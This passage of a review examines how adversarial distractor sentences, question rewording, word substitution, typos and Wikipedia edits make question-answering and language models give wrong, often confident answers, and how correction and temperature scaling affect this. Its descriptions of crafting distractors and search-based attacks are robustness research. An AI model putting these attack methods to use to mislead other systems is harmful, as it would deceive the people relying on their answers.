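| move | 1 ("leave") | 2 |
| 1880 | 2 | 1.6 ("1881") |
| Total | 5 | 7.2 |

If the passage has 150 words and all the other words score 0, softmax gives "Prague" a probability of 0.50 before the distractor is added. Afterwards "Chicago" has 0.82 and "Prague" 0.09, so the model is much more confident in the wrong answer than it was in the right one. A person would rule out Chicago because the name and year are wrong, but together these mismatches lower its score by only 0.8 points.

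A substitution within the passage can have the same effect. If "western fort" becomes "eastern fort" in a passage that already mentions an eastern fort, a question about the eastern fort then has two good matches. Passages often mention related things side by side, such as two teams or two years, and a word's GloVe neighbours tend to be related to it in this way. Random substitution could therefore occasionally turn an ordinary sentence into a distractor. It is unknown how often this happened in the study by Wu and colleagues.

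### Sentences added to distract

To produce their distractors, Jia and Liang changed key words in the question, picked a false answer of the same type as the right one, and combined the two into a statement. Crowdworkers then corrected the grammar and threw out sentences that contradicted the right answer. For example, the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" produced the distractor "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." In the main version of the attack, they tried up to five such sentences for each question and kept the most damaging one.

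When Jia and Liang added a distractor sentence to each passage, the average F1 score of 16 published models fell from 75.4 to 36.4. In the four models they studied most closely, 96.6% of the new errors were spans from the added sentence, compared with only 27.3% of the new errors people made on the same material. With one randomly chosen distractor instead of the worst of five, human F1 fell only from 92.6 to 89.2.

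Two other patterns suggest that models rely on matching words. The BiDAF ensemble, which combines several trained copies of the model, more often answered correctly despite the distractor when the original passage repeated the question's wording. The passage shared a run of four words with the question in 41.5% of these successes, compared with 21.0% of the failures. Distractors were also less likely to cause errors on short questions. Changing one word leaves the distractor with few words in common with a short question, but many with a long one.

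Distractors chosen to fool one model usually fooled others too. Those selected against Match-LSTM cut the F1 of the single BiDAF model from 75.5 to about 40. *Adversarial Examples* also tried ten-word strings of gibberish, built by a search that could use words from the question. These hurt the targeted model even more, with an average F1 of 6.7 across four models, but hurt the other models much less. Sentences that resemble the question evidently exploit something the models share.

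*Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) re-examined distractors that had failed to change the model's answer. It measured how much each question word contributed to the model's answer, then rewrote the distractors to keep the nouns that contributed most. In one case, the question contained the word "hotel" but the passage did not. Adding "The Vikings stayed at Chicago hotel" to the passage changed the model's answer, although the question was about the Panthers.

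These results show that the errors gather on one rival answer. Confident errors require this, but it does not prove that the model was confident, because it might choose the distractor with a probability of 0.31 over the right answer at 0.30. Jia and Liang don't report confidence. Their gibberish search did use the model's probabilities, but it stopped as soon as the top answer was completely wrong, so it did not select for high confidence.

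Distractors can also make the entropy formula overstate confidence, because BiDAF chooses the start and end of an answer separately. On 5.0% of its failures, the single BiDAF model gave an answer longer than 29 words, the length of the longest right answer in the development set. Jia and Liang explain that a distractor can attract the end of the answer but not the start. If the start and end distributions are both sharply peaked, the formula still gives such a span high confidence.

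### Questions that change while the answer stays

The best direct evidence on probability comes from changing the question. Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, attacked a BERT-large model trained on SQuAD 2.0, which includes unanswerable questions. They replaced names or other words with alternatives of the same type and searched for a new question to which the model gave the same answer with a higher probability.

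| Original question | Replacement | Answer both times | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was Fort Caroline renamed to after the Spanish attack? | "Robert Oppenheimer" for "Fort Caroline" | San Mateo | 0.98, then 0.99 |
| What percentage of Victorians are Christian? | "Girlish" for "Christian" | 61.1% | 0.92, then 0.93 |
| What city in Victoria is called the cricket ground of Australia? | "the Delhi Metro Rail Corporation Limited" for "Australia" | Melbourne | 0.63, then 0.75 |

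The passage about the fort doesn't mention renaming a physicist, so the right response is "no answer", which the model had learned to give. The phrase "After the Spanish attack" and the expectation of a name were apparently enough for it to answer anyway.

Such questions were easy to find. Replacing one name, with 32 candidates to choose from, worked for 34% of the questions that the model had answered. Allowing up to six rounds of replacement, with 256 candidates at each step, raised this to 54.7%. Replacing other kinds of words worked for as many as 95%, but in samples of 100 successes, only 51% of these questions were well formed and needed a different answer or none, compared with 84% of those with replaced names. This leaves roughly 46% of the questions open to a valid attack by name replacement.

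Where the attack worked, changing the question raised the average probability of the answer from 72.9% to 78.2%. The search accepted only questions that raised the probability, so this increase doesn't show how a typical change of meaning affects confidence. Welbl and colleagues also stopped each search at the first success, and a longer search would have raised the probability further. They also tried using unrelated questions from a large collection, but this rarely worked, so the model wasn't ignoring the question altogether.

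The model was already less confident and less accurate on the vulnerable questions, where its answer survived the attack. Its original probability averaged 83.8% on questions that resisted the attack. Its exact-match score was 56.4% on the vulnerable questions, against 73.0% on the whole test set. Vulnerable questions were also slightly longer, which agrees with what Jia and Liang found for distractors. RoBERTa, a later model of BERT's type, was vulnerable on 34.5% of questions. BERT was also vulnerable on about nine in ten of those, so the weakness seems to depend on the question as well as the model.

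The same BERT architecture did much better on distractor sentences than the 2017 models, but it still made many errors, with an F1 of 66.0 on the worst-of-five version.

A model that has learned to answer "no answer" can still use that option in the wrong places. *It's Morphin' Time! Combating Linguistic Discrimination with Inflectional Perturbations* (2020) changed word endings, as a speaker of another variety of English might, which introduced grammatical errors but kept the meaning. Models trained on SQuAD 2.0 then tended to switch to "no answer" on questions that did have one, and they handled answerable questions 12% to 18% worse than models trained on the first version of SQuAD. By contrast, when a well-chosen wrong person or place was swapped in, models still gave an answer, even though it was wrong.

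This also qualifies the idea that familiar words always leave a model's confidence intact. Wrong word endings mostly produce real words too, but a model that can call a question unanswerable may do so when it is unsure. The models that Wu and colleagues compared could not, because they were trained to find an answer in every passage. In a side experiment by Welbl and colleagues, BERT trained on the first version of SQuAD was twice as vulnerable to the simplest attack on names, at 70% against 34%. They caution that this result is hard to interpret, because such a model has no defined way to respond to an unanswerable question.

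### Rewording the passage

Plain paraphrase barely raised the number of errors in the comparison by Wu and colleagues. It left the sentence with the answer unchanged and usually kept names and numbers, which are most of what a model that relies on matching uses. They therefore designed a targeted version. They removed each word of the passage in turn and ranked it as important if removing it lowered the model's confidence in a right answer or raised its confidence in a wrong one. The rewriting system then had to paraphrase the passage without the five most important words.

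On 1,000 SQuAD questions, this lowered F1 from 89.96 to 84.55. Many of the forbidden words also occurred in the question, so the attack removed word overlap between question and passage that a matching model relies on. A person would find some of these passages harder too, especially if a forbidden word had no good synonym.

One example is the question "Who led the Broncos with 105 receptions?" (a reception is a caught pass). The right answer is Demaryius Thomas, but after the paraphrase the model answered Emmanuel Sanders.

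| Original | Targeted paraphrase |
|---|---|
| "Veteran receiver Demaryius Thomas led the team with 105 receptions for 1,304 yards" | "The veteran earman Demaryius Thomas was leading a team of 1,304 yards" |

The paraphrase omits the 105 receptions, the one fact the question asks about. It also changes a receiver into an "earman" and a team into something measured in yards. Sanders is still listed with 76 catches, and he is now the only player there with any. The model's answer is still wrong, since 76 isn't 105 and Thomas is still the one "leading a team". But a careful reader would say that the passage no longer answers the question, so the error is partly due to the paraphrase.

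The example also rewrites the sentence containing the answer, which plain paraphrase leaves unchanged. Wu and colleagues don't say whether the targeted attack did this throughout. If it did, some of the fall in F1 may come from rewriting that sentence and not from avoiding the five words. Running plain paraphrase on the answer sentences too would separate the two effects. The human check covered only plain paraphrases, so it's also unclear how many of the targeted ones kept their meaning.

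Wu and colleagues give no confidence figures for this attack, and its likely effect on confidence is unclear. Removing the overlap between the question and the right answer weakens support for that answer without strengthening support for another, which should produce low-confidence errors. But the attack also picks out words whose removal makes the model surer of a wrong answer, and avoiding those words should produce confident errors.

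### Rewording the question

Users are more likely to reword a question than a passage. In *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) looked for simple rewriting rules that keep a question's meaning but flip the model's answer from right to wrong. They tested the same software version of BiDAF that Wu and colleagues later used, though their description doesn't mention ELMo. Changing "What is" to "What's" flipped 1% of the model's right answers, and doubling the question mark flipped 3%. Asked "How long is the Rhine?", the model correctly answered "1,230 km". With the extra question mark, it answered "more than 1,050,000".

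Some flips were less serious. For a question about another name for an oncorhynchus, the model's answer changed from "chum salmon" to "keta", the second half of the same fish's scientific name. These flips show oversensitivity, but Ribeiro and colleagues only counted them and did not report how sure the model was.

Gan and Ng (2019), in *Improving the Robustness of Question Answering Systems to Question Paraphrasing*, compared mild rewording with rewording that leads towards a wrong answer. For the mild set, they paraphrased SQuAD questions with a neural network and kept 1,062 paraphrases that two annotators both judged equivalent to the original. They wrote the misleading set of 56 questions by hand, using words that appear in the passage near a wrong answer of the right type.

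| Model | F1 before and after mild rewording | F1 before and after misleading rewording |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.78, then 87.63 | 89.31, then 63.18 |
| DrQA | 76.25, then 74.25 | 81.02, then 48.94 |
| BiDAF | 76.85, then 73.51 | 81.55, then 38.30 |

One passage says that Doctor Who instalments "have been televised since 1963" and that the series moved to HDTV in 2009. Asked "In what year did Doctor Who begin being shown in HDTV?", the model answered 2009. Asked "Since what year has Doctor Who been televised in HDTV?", it answered 1963. The second question means the same as the first but uses the words "since", "been" and "televised", which appear in the part of the passage about 1963.

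The misleading set has only 56 questions, and BERT's drop in exact match amounts to 14 of them. Gan and Ng also chose only passages that offered a tempting wrong answer, so we can't infer much from the result about how often users would happen to use such a wording. Even so, the gap between the two sets is large for all three models. Whether the new wording moves towards a rival answer seems to matter more than how far it moves. In the terms of the Tesla example, misleading rewording adds points to the rival, which can produce a confident error. But Gan and Ng's main results are exact match and F1 scores, which don't show how confident the models were in those errors.

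### Edits that people really made

Artificial distractors and paraphrases may overstate the danger from ordinary changes to text. *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* replaced SQuAD passages with edited versions from Wikipedia's revision history, keeping only those that still contained the answer to at least one question. None of 16 BERT-type models lost more than 1.0% of its F1 on the first version of SQuAD, or more than 1.52% on SQuAD 2.0.

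All 16 models got worse at answerable SQuAD 2.0 questions, but ten got slightly better at unanswerable ones, a difference the overall figures hide. This would happen if unfamiliar edits made the models more likely to predict "no answer", much as wrong word endings did. The study reports only whether answers were right, so its results can't show whether the models became less confident.

Two annotators, with a third to settle disagreements, checked 210 cases in which an edit had turned at least one model's right answer into a wrong one. A person could still find the right answer in 86% of them, so changed meaning was a minor cause of these errors, though it could be a major one under word substitution.

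Some of the edits also caused errors in GPT-4o, a much stronger model from OpenAI released in 2024. The study tested it on 234 questions that the BERT-type models had answered wrongly after the passages were edited. GPT-4o's responses contained the right answer for 218 questions with the original passages and 201 with the edited ones. This drop is larger than ordinary edits would cause, because the questions were selected from known failures.

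Neither the type nor the size of an edit predicted whether it would cause errors. Improvements to the writing led to wrong answers, and vandalism sometimes led to right ones. Whether the edit changed the sentence with the answer mattered far more. That sentence was unchanged for 34.5% of the answerable questions that some model got wrong after the edit, compared with 71.5% of those that every model still got right.

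In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, word substitution could alter the sentence containing the answer, but plain paraphrase could not. Part of the difference between their effects may therefore come from where the changes fell, rather than from swapped words being more misleading. Applying both perturbations to the same sentences and recording the confidence of each new error would show how much of the difference is due to location.

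## Do large language models show the same pattern?

The evidence so far suggests that large language models show the same pattern only partly. In some ordinary language models, light typos seem to add mainly low-confidence errors, as character noise did in reading comprehension models trained on clean text. But a newer type of language model stays almost certain of its answers when typos make them wrong. In a grading experiment, synonyms reduced accuracy more than typos did, but this result doesn't cover confidence. None of the studies below counts confident errors under character noise, word substitution and paraphrase for the same model and questions, and none covers the largest models of 2026.

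### Typos and missing accents in French

Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, tested six language models on French multiple-choice questions containing character noise of the kind ordinary users produce. They removed apostrophes ("j'ai" became "jai"), removed accents ("école" became "ecole") or replaced a letter with its neighbour on a French keyboard. The questions came from seven tasks, including reading comprehension, mathematics and rating product reviews. The models were three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 and three of Google's Gemma-3. Earlier tests such as MULTYPO, which covers keyboard typos in several languages, measured how well models did the task but not the probabilities behind their answers.

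Every question had a lightly altered version and a heavier one, which added more changes to the light version. In the heavier version, typos or missing accents affected 10% of the words, and missing apostrophes affected 5%. A typo changed only one letter of a word, never the first, and couldn't produce another common French word. Wu and colleagues used much stronger noise, which could alter about three quarters of all five-letter words. Yu and colleagues' changes also nearly always preserved the meaning. After checks by two language models and three human reviewers, they replaced only four of the 4,200 questions.

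They measured confidence without letting the models reason first. Each prompt ended with the French for "The correct option is (", and they calculated the log-probability of each possible continuation, such as "A)", averaged over its tokens. A softmax across the options converted these averages to probabilities, and the confidence is the probability of the chosen option.

The averaging probably lowers the scores. If the letter and the bracket are separate tokens and the bracket is almost certain, averaging halves the gap between the options' log-probabilities. With two options, a confidence of 0.8 would then be about 0.94 without averaging.

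On 3,360 test questions, the heavier changes lowered accuracy by 0.63 to 1.79 percentage points, depending on the model. Keyboard typos lowered accuracy the most in all six models, by 0.89 to 4.02 points. Missing accents did less harm, although they affected the same proportion of words. Comparing typos with apostrophe changes is less fair, because the apostrophe changes affected half as many words.

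Keyboard typos had little effect on reading comprehension for five of the six models. On the 160 passages with typos, their number of correct answers changed by no more than three, and Gemma-3-27B did slightly better with typos than without. Gemma-3-4B, the smallest model, fell from 84.4% to 76.9%.

### Were the extra errors confident?

Yu and colleagues count a wrong answer as a high-confidence error if its confidence is at least 0.8. The table shows their percentages as numbers of answers and compares the original questions with the more heavily changed versions.

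| Model | Wrong answers | Confident errors | Share of errors that were confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 875, then 935 | 260, then 267 | 30%, then 29% |
| Qwen3-14B | 726, then 770 | 271, then 264 | 37%, then 34% |
| Qwen3-32B | 650, then 673 | 94, then 83 | 14%, then 12% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1,263, then 1,308 | 825, then 784 | 65%, then 60% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 811, then 850 | 594, then 606 | 73%, then 71% |
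| Gemma-3-27B | 717, then 738 | 559, then 567 | 78%, then 77% |

Across the six models, the changes added 232 wrong answers, but the total number of confident errors fell by 32. The number of confident errors rose in three models and fell in three, while the share of errors that were confident fell in all six. These shifts are small, so the safest reading is that the changes added errors without adding many confident ones.

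The choice of model mattered far more than the typos. On the original questions, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B had similar accuracy (78.7% and 80.7%), but Gemma-3-27B made about six times as many confident errors. The larger Gemma-3 models made fewer errors than the smallest one, but a higher share of their errors were confident, so it is risky to assume that even larger models make mostly unsure errors.

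A confidence threshold of 0.8 set on clean text would have worked almost as well on the altered text. Yu and colleagues plotted accuracy against confidence, and the curves for clean and altered text were nearly the same between 0.8 and 1.0. Accuracy changed more at lower confidence. In the band from 0.4 to 0.5, Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell from 50.9% to 33.6%, while its average confidence stayed at about 0.46. A threshold of 0.8 would reject the extra wrong answers in that band.

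Most flips also came from questions on which the model's top two options had been close in probability before any change. Yu and colleagues sorted each model's right answers by this gap, called the margin. The quarter with the smallest margins supplied between 83% and 94% of the flips under the heavier changes in five of the six models, and 63% in the sixth, Gemma-3-4B. One question asked for 30,000 divided by 10 and then by 10 again. Qwen3-14B still chose 300 after some of the words had lost their accents, but switched to a wrong option when one more word did.

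### What the French results leave open

A small margin on the original question doesn't guarantee low confidence in the new answer, and the net counts don't show whether the new errors were confident. In Qwen3-14B, the heavier changes turned 90 right answers wrong and 46 wrong answers right. Confident errors fell by seven, but all 90 new errors could still have been confident if 97 earlier confident errors had disappeared, either because the model corrected the answer or because its confidence dropped below 0.8.

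For each flip, Yu and colleagues also recorded how far the right answer's lead over its strongest rival fell, in log-probability. We can use this to make a rough guess at how confident the flips were. A wrong answer with confidence of 0.8 must be at least four times as probable as the right answer, which is a lead of at least ln 4, or 1.39.

| Model family | Average fall in the right answer's lead | Confidence in the wrong answer, if half the fall came after the two were level |
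|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.87 to 1.46 | About 0.61 to 0.67 |
| Gemma-3 | 3.35 to 3.81 | About 0.84 to 0.87 |

The last column assumes two options and an even split of the fall, and neither assumption holds for every question. Still, the difference between the families is large. The flips in Qwen3 were probably mostly unsure errors. Many of the flips in Gemma-3 may have been confident errors, and other confident errors may have disappeared at the same time.

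Misspelt words may even have misled the Gemma-3 models, much as "loral" can act like "moral" in a model that reads letters. Yu and colleagues also deleted the altered words and measured the right answer's lead again. Over all questions, models did better with the misspelt words than without them, so these words still carried useful information. On the questions that flipped, however, Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B did better without them. Part of this is a selection effect, because those questions are in the group only if the misspelt version failed, and almost any other version would look better.

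The counts of confident errors also combine all three kinds of slip, so they would not show whether, for example, keyboard typos increased confident errors while missing accents reduced them.

### A language model that stays certain

Most language models write from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with every position in its answer hidden, then fills them in over several steps, beginning where its confidence is highest. *Unsure but Certain* (Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran, 2026) tested two such models with swapped letters, keyboard typos, inserted letters and deleted words.

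The main example is LLaDA-8B on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. The model answered the same 400 problems with and without swapped letters. Confidence is the geometric mean of the answer tokens' probabilities, each recorded at the step when the model filled in that token.

| LLaDA-8B | Clean problems | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.0% | 37.3% |
| Average confidence | 0.988 | 0.982 |
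| Expected calibration error | 0.428 | 0.610 |
| AUROC | 0.666 | 0.575 |

Accuracy fell by almost 19 points, while confidence fell by less than one point. On the noisy problems, average confidence was only 0.0022 higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and the AUROC was not far above chance.

Yadav and colleagues describe LLaDA as highly certain on the vast majority of its mistakes under noise, and their averages show that noise increased the number of confident errors. LLaDA's average confidence on the 400 noisy problems was 0.982, so its answers fell short of full confidence by a combined total of about 7.2. Each answer with confidence below 0.8 adds more than 0.2 to that total, so there can have been at most 36 of them. LLaDA got 251 of the noisy problems wrong, so at least 215 of its errors had a confidence of 0.8 or higher. On the clean problems, it made only 176 errors in total.

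This is the opposite of the effect of character noise on BERT and BiDAF trained only on clean text. It looks more like BERT after training on noisy passages, when nearly all the remaining errors had high confidence. Only the outcome is similar, though, because LLaDA was already extremely confident on clean problems.

Yadav and colleagues offer an explanation based on earlier work suggesting that a diffusion model's confidence reflects how self-consistent its answer is. Given a misspelt problem, the model may settle on a coherent reading and solve it consistently. For example, if the model read "sixyt" as 16 instead of 60, every later step could follow correctly from the wrong number. The answer would be wrong, but nothing in the solution would lower the model's confidence.

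A simple classifier separated clean from noisy problems almost perfectly using LLaDA's internal activity, with scores of 0.996 to 0.997. That activity therefore contained information about the noise, but the information hardly affected the model's confidence. Noise is also an imperfect sign of error, since the model still solved more than a third of the noisy problems.

LLaDA lost more of its ability to rank right answers above wrong ones on noisy text than two ordinary language models of similar size, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. LLaMA-3-8B was also rarely highly certain about its mistakes. On clean text, the ordinary models had no consistent advantage, and one ranked answers less well than LLaDA.

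Some of the difference in confidence comes from how Yadav and colleagues had to calculate it. A diffusion model fills in a position when its probability is among the highest available, so this selection makes the recorded values high. After Yadav and colleagues rescaled the scores, much of the difference in high confidence between the two types of model disappeared, but the weaker ranking remained. Comparing BERT's confidence with BiDAF's raised a similar problem.

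Mathematics problems are also difficult to use for testing misspelling, because a character swap that alters a digit changes the problem itself. The model's answer could then be right for the text it received. Yu and colleagues avoided this by leaving all numbers unchanged.

### Models that return only a decision

Delaunay tested the effect of typos on decision models, which choose from a list of options in a single pass and write no text. His audit covers sorting and classification, not question answering, but it is relevant here because four of the five models use the same entropy-based confidence as Wu and colleagues, calculated from one distribution instead of two. With K options, this confidence is 1 − H(p)/ln K, where H(p) is the entropy before scaling.

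The fifth and largest model, Clef-27B, uses another formula:

confidence = (top probability − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

This formula gives 0 for a pure guess and 1 for complete certainty. In Delaunay's three-option example, where the top probability is 0.896, it gives a confidence of 0.844, compared with 0.632 for the entropy-based formula. If the top option is wrong and the threshold is 0.8, the answer counts as a confident error under this formula but an unsure error under the entropy-based one.

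Delaunay put typos into up to 20% of the longer words in short texts. The smallest model, Tev1-0.8B, had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. With typos in 20% of those words, its accuracy fell by 10 points and 17% of its decisions changed. Its expected calibration error, calculated from the top probability, rose by 0.030, but the margin of error includes zero. In the larger models for which he gives figures, only 5.0% to 8.3% of decisions changed.

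HANS, a test without typos, caused a much bigger problem. It consists of sentence pairs that share most of their words but may differ in meaning. For instance, "The guard beside the painter slept" contains the words "the painter slept" but doesn't mean that the painter slept. On these pairs, Tev1-0.8B was right 66.3% of the time, with an average top probability of 0.876. Its calibration error was 0.213, compared with 0.037 on the ordinary sentence pairs. The errors were concentrated on pairs like the one about the guard.

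Distractor sentences exposed the same weakness in reading comprehension models. This weakness was much less severe in the four larger decision models, which got between 89% and 94% of the HANS pairs right. Typos sometimes interfered with the shortcut. On a yes-or-no version of HANS, 20% typos slightly reduced the calibration error of Tev1-0.8B, apparently because the misspelt words no longer matched, but the change was well within the margin of error.

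The audit also gives a reason to be careful with entropy-based confidence. On HANS, the top probability separated Tev1-0.8B's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.677, compared with 0.589 for the entropy-based score. The number of options may explain the gap. The model chose among three, but HANS tests only whether the second sentence follows from the first, so Delaunay added together the probabilities of "contradicts" and "neither". If the model splits all its probability evenly between those two, the combined probability that the sentence doesn't follow is 1, yet the entropy-based confidence is just 0.37. On the other two datasets, where all three options mattered, the two measures performed nearly equally well.

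### Synonyms, typos and paraphrases in student answers

*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) covers all three kinds of perturbation. Deng and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-72B to grade science students' short answers and compared its grades with human ones. They gave the model the question, a reference answer, the grading guidelines and the student's answer. They then altered the students' answers with synonyms, typos, scanning errors, added words and paraphrases.

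Replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy and agreement with the human grades the most. Typos and scanning errors did less damage, and paraphrasing made almost no difference. For BERT, word substitution did more harm than character noise only after training on perturbed text. It makes some sense that a large language model would resemble BERT after that training, since it has probably read many misspelt words in its own training text.

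Some of the synonyms changed the meaning or broke the grammar. In two cases that Deng and colleagues examined, the model marked a right answer as wrong after such a change. Some of these apparent errors may be correct judgements of a changed text, as with word substitution in reading passages, so the harm from synonyms is probably smaller than it appears.

The study measured confidence only on unaltered answers. Deng and colleagues graded each answer ten times and kept a grade only if enough runs agreed. The table shows the loosest and strictest rules for right-or-wrong grading.

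| Agreement required | Answers graded | Accuracy on those answers | Wrong grades as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 55% | 98.2% | 77.4% | 22% |
| At least 95% (all ten runs) | 85.6% | 81.1% | 16% |

Nearly three quarters of the wrong grades remained even when all ten runs had to agree. By this measure, most of the grader's errors on unaltered text were confident. With five possible grades, requiring full agreement removed about half of the wrong grades but left 46% of the answers without a grade.

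Repeating the ten runs on the altered answers would show whether synonyms produce more unanimous errors than typos do, both in number and as a share of each type's errors. This would be a fairly easy way to repeat the comparison by Wu and colleagues on a language model, provided that people first removed the answers whose meaning had changed.

### Attacks on stated confidence

A deliberate attack can change both a model's answer and the confidence it states in words. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) report that their attacks lowered average stated confidence by up to 30%. In the most extreme case, the model changed its answer on every question it had originally got right. The main tests used Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo on general, medical and legal questions.

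These attacks searched for changes that reduced confidence, which would favour low-confidence errors. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how often a model stays confident when ordinary rewording makes its answer wrong. Whether a particular error fell below a threshold also depends on the model's initial confidence. A model that changes to a wrong answer as its confidence drops from 95% to 85% has still made a confident error at a threshold of 80%.

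The results are more relevant to attacks that aim to overload staff with withheld answers. Obadinma and Zhu also found that most of the common defences they tried didn't help or made things worse.

### Rewording only the instruction

Language models usually stay confident in an answer when the user rewords the instruction. Xia and colleagues tested this by having 11 models answer factual questions under ten versions of the instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". The questions themselves stayed the same, so this is a much milder change than paraphrasing a passage or a question.

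They compared ten ways of measuring confidence. For each question, they calculated the standard deviation of confidence across the instructions. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the average standard deviation was 0.01 for stated confidence and 0.06 for the probability of the answer. On PopQA, which asks about a wide range of people and things, the figures were 0.02 and 0.05.

This stability is less reassuring than it looks because the calculation included only the instructions that led to the same answer as the default one. It left out every case in which the rewording changed the answer, and those are the cases that could produce a new confident error.

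In a second experiment, Xia and colleagues kept the instruction fixed, sampled ten answers to each question with some randomness, and sorted the answers by meaning. They measured how much further apart the confidence scores were for answers with different meanings than for answers with the same meaning. A score of 0 on this measure means that a change in the answer's meaning made no difference to confidence.

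| Way of measuring confidence | SciQ | PopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated in words | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Probability that the model calls its answer true | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Classifier that reads the model's activity before it answers | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The last method makes its estimate before there is an answer, so the estimate can't depend on it. Stated confidence could depend on the answer but hardly did. A score of 0.03 suggests that a model that states a confidence of 0.90 for "gravity" would typically state about 0.87 or 0.93 for "condensation".

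That could plausibly cause confident errors. If a typo, a synonym or a new phrasing makes the model switch from a right answer to a wrong one, its stated confidence might barely change, and the wrong answer would then pass a threshold of 0.8. But the different answers in this experiment came from random sampling, not from altered text. Altering the text might lower the model's confidence in every possible answer at once, and random sampling can't show whether it does.

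## What reduces confident errors on perturbed text?

A confident error goes away if the model finds the right answer or if its confidence drops below the threshold. Correcting the text, training on altered text and combining several models are all meant to produce more right answers. Rescaling the confidence, or testing whether the answer stays the same when the text is reworded, changes only the reported confidence. Lowering confidence helps only if wrong answers lose more of it than right ones, because otherwise the system withholds right answers along with wrong ones.

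### Correcting the text first

Homoglyphs should be the easiest perturbation to undo. Wu and colleagues took theirs from a published list, and a program could use the same list in reverse, replacing each Cyrillic "a" with a Latin one before the model reads the passage. They didn't test this. If the program restored every passage exactly, their BERT model trained on clean SQuAD text would make 1,732 errors instead of 4,028. The model made slightly more, 1,856, when trained on fully perturbed text. The program would have to leave real Russian or Greek words alone, and it would miss any look-alike that isn't on the list.

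Typos are harder to handle because one word can be misspelled in many ways. In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) placed a separate network in front of a classifier to guess the intended words. The network represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and the unordered letters in between, so "beuatiful" and "beautiful" give it the same input. It also uses the surrounding words.

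They tested it on BERT, which labelled film reviews as positive or negative. The attacker could change one letter per review and tried every permitted change until the label flipped.

| Defence | Accuracy on clean reviews | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% |
| Training on random misspellings | 90.2% | 41.0% |
| Training on successful attacks | 89.6% | 47.0% |
| Ordinary spelling corrector | 89.0% | 67.0% |
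| Word-guessing network | 88.3% | 75.0% |

In the version shown in the last row, the network puts "a" in place of any word it can't identify. Another version passes those words to a second network with a larger vocabulary. That version had a lower word error rate, 6.9% against 10.6%, but its accuracy under attack was slightly lower, at 73.0%. Pruthi and colleagues explain that an attacker benefits from having many outputs to choose from, and replacing every unidentified word with "a" removes most of that choice.

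The method can also damage correct text. On a test of whether two sentences mean the same, the version that inserts "a" lowered BERT's accuracy on clean text from 89.0% to 84.0%, because it changed correctly spelled names. This would probably matter more in question answering, where the answer is often a name. The results cover only accuracy, so they don't show how confident the model was in its remaining errors.

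The French study is more recent and found a more modest benefit. Yu and colleagues ran their questions through LanguageTool, a spelling and grammar checker, and accepted a suggestion only if it restored an apostrophe or accent, or replaced one letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. These rules match how they had damaged the text, so the test favours correction. Even so, correction regained only 0.21 to 0.92 percentage points of accuracy on the more heavily altered questions, depending on the model.

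Across the six models, correction turned 517 wrong answers right and 413 right answers wrong. Many of the 413 had probably been right by luck. In Qwen3-8B, for example, the heavier changes had turned about 55 wrong answers right, and correction turned 52 right answers wrong.

Correction can at best return a model to its behaviour on clean text, where some models are already overconfident. After correction, Gemma-3-27B's expected calibration error (ECE) on the heavily altered questions fell only slightly, from 16.63 to 16.41 points.

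### Why a spelling corrector misses a real word

When word substitution turns "forces" into "troops", there is no misspelling to correct. A context-aware corrector might flag "conservative troops" as odd in a physics passage, but it would still have to work out the original word. If "western fort" becomes "eastern fort", even the context doesn't reveal the change. Substitutions that fit their sentence are also the most likely to strengthen a wrong answer, so correction misses much of what causes confident errors.

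Some typos have the same effect because, as Pruthi and colleagues note, changing a letter can produce another real word. Yu and colleagues kept a few such cases among their examples of missing accents and apostrophes, including "d'une" ("of a"), which becomes "dune".

A spelling corrector can also turn character noise into a word substitution. "Eest" is one letter away from both "east" and "west". If the corrector picks the wrong one, the model receives a familiar word with the opposite meaning instead of a misspelling that might have lowered its confidence.

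### Rescaling confidence with a temperature

Temperature scaling divides every score by a constant T before the softmax step. If the options have scores s₁ to sₙ, the probability of option i becomes

pᵢ = e^(sᵢ/T) / (e^(s₁/T) + e^(s₂/T) + … + e^(sₙ/T))

Temperature scaling divides a model's scores by a number T before softmax converts them to probabilities. A value of T above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, and a value below 1 pushes them apart. The order stays the same, so the model gives the same answer. Suppose a model scores a wrong option at 4, the right one at 2 and two others at 0. Raising T from 1 to 2 lowers the wrong option's probability from about 85% to 61%, but the model still chooses it.

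| T | Wrong option | Right option | Each other option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 1 (no scaling) | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 2.38 | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.10 |

At a threshold of 0.8, the answer is a confident error in the first two rows and an unsure error in the last, though it is equally wrong in all three.

Yu and colleagues fitted temperatures of 0.82 for Qwen3-32B and 2.38 for Gemma-3-27B on 840 unaltered questions kept apart from the test, then applied them to the altered questions. On the heavier changes, Gemma-3-27B's calibration error fell from 16.63 to 3.10 points, and the error fell in the other five models too. Fitting on altered questions instead would have made little difference, since Gemma-3-27B's temperature would have been 2.37. But even the heavier changes were light, lowering accuracy by less than two points. A perturbation that lowered it by 20 points might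 well require a different temperature.

Better calibration can increase the number of confident errors. Qwen3-32B was slightly underconfident, so its fitted temperature is below 1, which raises its confidence in every answer, right or wrong. Its calibration error on the heavier changes fell from 4.57 to 1.50 points, but the number of errors with confidence above 0.8 cannot have fallen.

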